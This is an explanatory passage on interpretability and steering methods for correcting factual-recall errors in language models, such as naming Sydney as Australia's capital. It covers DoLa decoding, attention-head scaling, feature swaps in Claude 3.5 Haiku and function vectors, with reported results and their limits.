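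Results were similar on FACTOR, where a model has to pick the true continuation of a news passage. LLaMA-7B rose from 58% to 63%, Pythia fell from 51% to 48%, and the other eight models changed by at most one point.

The mistake doesn't affect the original results for answers that the models wrote themselves. Da Silva and colleagues couldn't repeat those because OpenAI had withdrawn the version of GPT-3 that judged the answers. The mistake also doesn't affect a choice between "Seattle" and "Olympia" at a single token. For that choice, it matters more that DoLa does so little in most later models even when scored correctly.

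### When both cities rise together

Da Silva and colleagues used a logit lens to look for the reason. On average across TruthfulQA, the probabilities of the right and wrong answers both stayed low through the early layers and then began to rise at the same layer. OLMo already showed this pattern after 100 billion tokens of training.

Suppose Seattle rises from 0.05 to 0.50 and Olympia from 0.03 to 0.30:

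| City | Early layer | Final layer | Growth | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.05 | 0.50 | ×10 | 2.30 |
| Olympia | 0.03 | 0.30 | ×10 | 2.30 |

Both cities grow tenfold and get the same score. The contrast has removed Seattle's lead without giving any reason to prefer Olympia.

If the early layer instead gives every word the same probability, DoLa divides all the final probabilities by the same number, and Seattle stays ahead. This may explain why Llama-3 8B, Mistral and OLMo score nearly the same with and without DoLa.

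The averaged curves are weaker evidence than the test scores because DoLa depends on ratios. Probabilities of 0.001 and 0.00001 both look like zero on an ordinary graph, but dividing by them gives log scores that differ by 4.6. So two curves that seem to start together could still differ enough for DoLa to use. The test scores suggest that they don't in most of these models, at least for common misconceptions. Capitals could be different, since Hu and colleagues saw the bigger city ahead of the capital in the middle layers of several models.

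### Choosing the layer by attention

One attempt to improve DoLa keeps its scores and changes how it picks the early layer. Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026), in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, look at how strongly each layer attends to each earlier token. One version picks the layer whose attention differs most from the final layer's. The others pick the layer with the most widely spread attention or the most concentrated. These are the shares for true answers on TruthfulQA:

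| Model | Ordinary | DoLa | Most different attention | Most spread | Most concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 40.4% | 56.5% | 56.2% | 55.4% | 62.8% |
| LLaMA-65B | 46.5% | 58.7% | 59.0% | 59.7% | 59.2% |
| Gemma-7B | 47.5% | 57.7% | 57.7% | 57.6% | 58.2% |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 48.0% | 56.3% | 56.4% | 56.3% | 56.3% |

Results improve much over DoLa only with LLaMA-7B, and only when the rule selects for concentrated attention. That version of the rule selected a range of layers from 22 to 30, while DoLa selected layer 16, the lowest available to it, for more than 80% of tokens.

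On Mistral, picking the layer with the most spread-out attention gives the same score as picking the one with the most concentrated attention, so the choice of layer seems to make almost no difference. Yet every version beats ordinary decoding by about 8 points, while Da Silva and colleagues found no gain for the same model once they scored it correctly. Sakai and colleagues follow the original evaluation protocol and don't discuss the scoring error, so much of their improvement over ordinary decoding may again come from the length bias. Their comparisons among the layer rules could still be informative.

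They tested only multiple-choice questions and left free-form answers for later work, so it is unknown whether their version would help a model write Olympia.

### Turning an attention head down

DoLa does not change the model's internal computation. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, which introduced the planted-capital test, also changes individual attention heads while the model runs. The researchers wanted to control whether the model, given the prompt "The capital of Poland is London", answered Warsaw from memory or London from the prompt.

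They measured how much each of Pythia-1.4B's 384 heads added to the logits of the two cities, using 200 prompts. From the heads that consistently favoured one side, they picked a "memory head", which supports the memorised capital, and an "in-context head", which supports the planted one. They then multiplied a head's output by a number α. An α of 1 changes nothing, 2 doubles the head's contribution, 0 removes it, and a negative number reverses it.

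The best setting for the memory head was −0.7. Over all 62,992 prompts, it raised the share of answers naming the planted city from 26% to 86% and cut the share naming the true capital from 43% to 4%. It also removed the model's tendency to give the true capital more often for frequently mentioned countries; the model now almost never gave the true capital of any country.

Steering the model towards the true capital was much harder. Turning up the memory head raised the share of answers naming the true capital only from 43% to 50%, and turning down the in-context head did no better. The researchers suggest that the MLPs hold much of the memorised knowledge, so changing attention alone may not be enough to bring it out.

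The same settings failed on CounterFact, a broader set of facts such as who made a product. Planted and memorised answers both became less common, and more answers were neither. The words the memory head supports most are largely geographical, so the head seems to handle places rather than truth in general.

### Pushing down the word in the prompt

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studied a similar contest with 10,000 prompts built from CounterFact. One prompt redefines the iPhone as a Google product and then asks who developed it. The smallest GPT-2 model scored the true answer higher than the planted one in only 4% of cases, and Pythia-6.9B did so in 30%.

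Two of GPT-2's 144 attention heads accounted for most of the effect favoring the true answer. When that answer was "Apple", they mostly attended to "Google" and lowered its score, rather than attending to "iPhone" and raising the score of "Apple" as one might expect. Switching both off reduced true answers from about 4% to under 1%.

Ortu and colleagues then multiplied these heads' attention to the planted word by 5, and did the same with three heads in Pythia. True answers rose to 50% in both models. That is a big effect for changing two or three attention values, though they chose the multiplier by searching for the one that produced the most true answers.

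This looks more promising than the 43% to 50% from turning up the memory head. Ortu and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the difference, including their wider range of topics, the framing of the prompts, and their more targeted change. Also, before any change, Pythia-1.4B already gave the true capital more often than either of their models gave the true answer.

#### Two cities from the same memory

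A contest between Sydney and Canberra differs from both of these. London is in the prompt and Warsaw is in the model's memory, so some heads copy London while others recall Warsaw, and researchers can change the two groups of heads separately. After "The capital of Australia is", the model has to recall both cities, probably from the same vector for Australia. The heads that Ortu and colleagues strengthened would have no planted word to attend to.

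A head that recalls facts about Australia may well support both cities. If it adds a to Canberra's logit and b to Sydney's, multiplying its output by α changes Canberra's margin directly by

(α − 1) × (a − b).

If the memory head adds a = 2 to Warsaw's score and b = 0 to London's, changing α from 1 to −0.7 lowers Warsaw's margin by 3.4, which can easily change the answer. If the head instead adds 2 to Canberra and 3 to Sydney, doubling its output lowers Canberra's margin by 1, and switching it off raises the margin by 1.

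The copying heads matter when the question itself names the wrong city, as in "The capital of the state containing Los Angeles is". Stronger attention from the heads that make copied words less likely might stop a model from repeating Los Angeles. But this would only prevent repetition, so it would not help a model that names Los Angeles when asked for the capital of California.

### Swapping Texas for California

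In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic changed which place Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024, represented internally, and left the word "capital" unchanged. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for the model's MLPs with 30 million units called features, many of which respond to one recognisable idea.

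Claude answers Austin when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. An attribution graph of this question contains separate groups of features for Dallas, for Texas, for the idea of a capital, and for naming a capital. Some of the capital features respond to the word "capital" in several languages, so they depend less on one wording than the small models that Jang and colleagues trained do.

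To test the graph, Lindsey and colleagues changed these groups of features in the real model. Suppressing the Dallas features led the model to name other states' capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital led it to complete the sentence with things that aren't capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas question and added the California features from a question about Oakland, Claude answered Sacramento.

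California is a useful choice because its capital isn't its largest city. If the model simply named the best-known city of whichever state its features represented, the swap should have produced Los Angeles. The state features seem to have determined which state the answer came from, while something else in the question made the answer a capital. This fits the sum that Chughtai and colleagues describe.

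But the swap covers a single state, and Claude answered the original question correctly. Showing that California's features can lead to Sacramento doesn't explain why another model would answer Los Angeles. The swap also doesn't measure how close Claude came to answering Los Angeles.

Suppressing a group of features meant setting it to a negative multiple of its usual value, which goes further than switching it off. Features for places outside the United States needed a stronger push than those for states before the answer changed. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that such places fit less naturally into the mechanism the model uses to answer this question. However, an experiment with a strong enough push may show what a model can do under unusual conditions more than what it normally does.

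The researchers say their method gives them a satisfying picture for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples come from these successes.

### A vector that means "name the capital"

A function vector is supposed to supply the task, rather than change the place as swapping features does. To make one for capitals, researchers give a model prompts that each contain ten solved examples, such as France and Paris or Japan and Tokyo. They average each attention head's output over many of these prompts, then add up the averages for the heads that matter most. To find those heads, they scramble the examples so they no longer make sense, put one head's average output back, and check how far the right answer recovers.

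They then give the model a country with no examples and add the vector to the residual stream at one layer:

new vector = old vector + λ × function vector,

where λ sets the strength. If it works, the model names the capital as though it had seen the examples. Like Merullo and colleagues' saved MLP update, the vector is the same for every country, so it can't contain the answer.

The original research relied on a handful of models. Da Silva and colleagues tested function vectors in 36 models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on tasks that included capitals, antonyms, past tenses and translation. Results on the capital task differed greatly between some models. In GPT-J, a vector built from 2 of the 448 attention heads worked nearly as well as any. In Mistral-7B v0.3, the vector had no useful effect until it included 128 of the 1,024 heads, and it kept improving up to 512.

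Across all the tasks, they compared each vector with the accuracy that the same model gets from five solved examples:

| Accuracy reached, relative to five examples | Original settings | Best settings found |
|---|---|---|
| At least half | 47% of cases | 76% of cases |
| At least 90% | 20% | 52% |
| All of it | 12% | 28% |

Each case is one model on one task. The right-hand column is optimistic because Da Silva and colleagues took the best result after trying many layers, strengths and numbers of heads. Even then, in about a quarter of cases, no setting reached half the accuracy of showing the model five examples. They compared the models' architectures and found no pattern that explained the differences.

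A function vector could still help correct the Sydney error. If it strengthened the relation's contribution enough, Canberra would overtake Sydney, as in the invented sum, without anyone giving the model the answer.

The vector would have to represent "capital", though. As with Merullo and colleagues' update, examples like Paris and Tokyo could produce a vector that means "main city", which would make the model more likely to answer Sydney. Accuracy over all countries would hardly reveal the problem, since in most countries the capital is also the main city. A better vector might come from pairs where the capital is not the largest city, such as Turkey and Ankara or Brazil and Brasília. The test would be whether it raises Canberra's margin over Sydney.

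### Explaining an error and fixing it

Steering can show that a component affects an answer, which a correlation can't. It is weaker evidence that the component caused a particular error. Reversing the memory head makes Pythia output London, but this doesn't mean a faulty memory head is why it outputs London in ordinary use. More convincing evidence would come from runs where the model outputs Sydney instead of Canberra. If a small change to one head, within its normal range, changed the answer to Canberra, and similar changes to other heads didn't, that head would be a good candidate for the cause of the error.

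A remedy doesn't need to explain anything, but it has to work before anyone knows the answer. The edits that raise Canberra's own score fail this test outright, and the repair method of Yu and colleagues trained on the answers to the facts it later tested. The methods here need less information, but all of them need some:

| Method | What one has to know or find first |
|---|---|
| DoLa | Which block of layers to search in each model |
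| Scaling a memory head | The right head in each model, and whether to trust memory or the prompt |
| Attending more to a planted word | Which word in the prompt is false |
| Swapping features for a place | Which place the answer should come from |
| Adding a function vector | That the question asks for a capital, and the right heads, layer and strength |

The function vector's requirement is the easiest to meet for this error, because the question usually contains the word "capital". Swapping one place for another doesn't help when the model answers Sydney, because it already has the right country.

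A remedy can also change answers that the model would have got right. Suppose a model knows 45 of the 50 state capitals, and a new decoding rule corrects 3 of its 5 errors. If the rule also spoils a tenth of the right answers, the expected score falls from 45 to 43.5. The rule raises the expected score only if it spoils fewer than 1 in 15 of the right answers.

Changes in both directions are common. Sakai and colleagues used LLaMA-33B to compare DoLa with the version that picks the most widely spread attention on TruthfulQA. The totals were fairly close, with DoLa answering 261 of 817 questions correctly and the attention version 237. But only 150 questions were answered correctly by both, while DoLa alone got 111 right and the attention version alone got 87. A single corrected example like Olympia is therefore weak evidence that a method helps overall.
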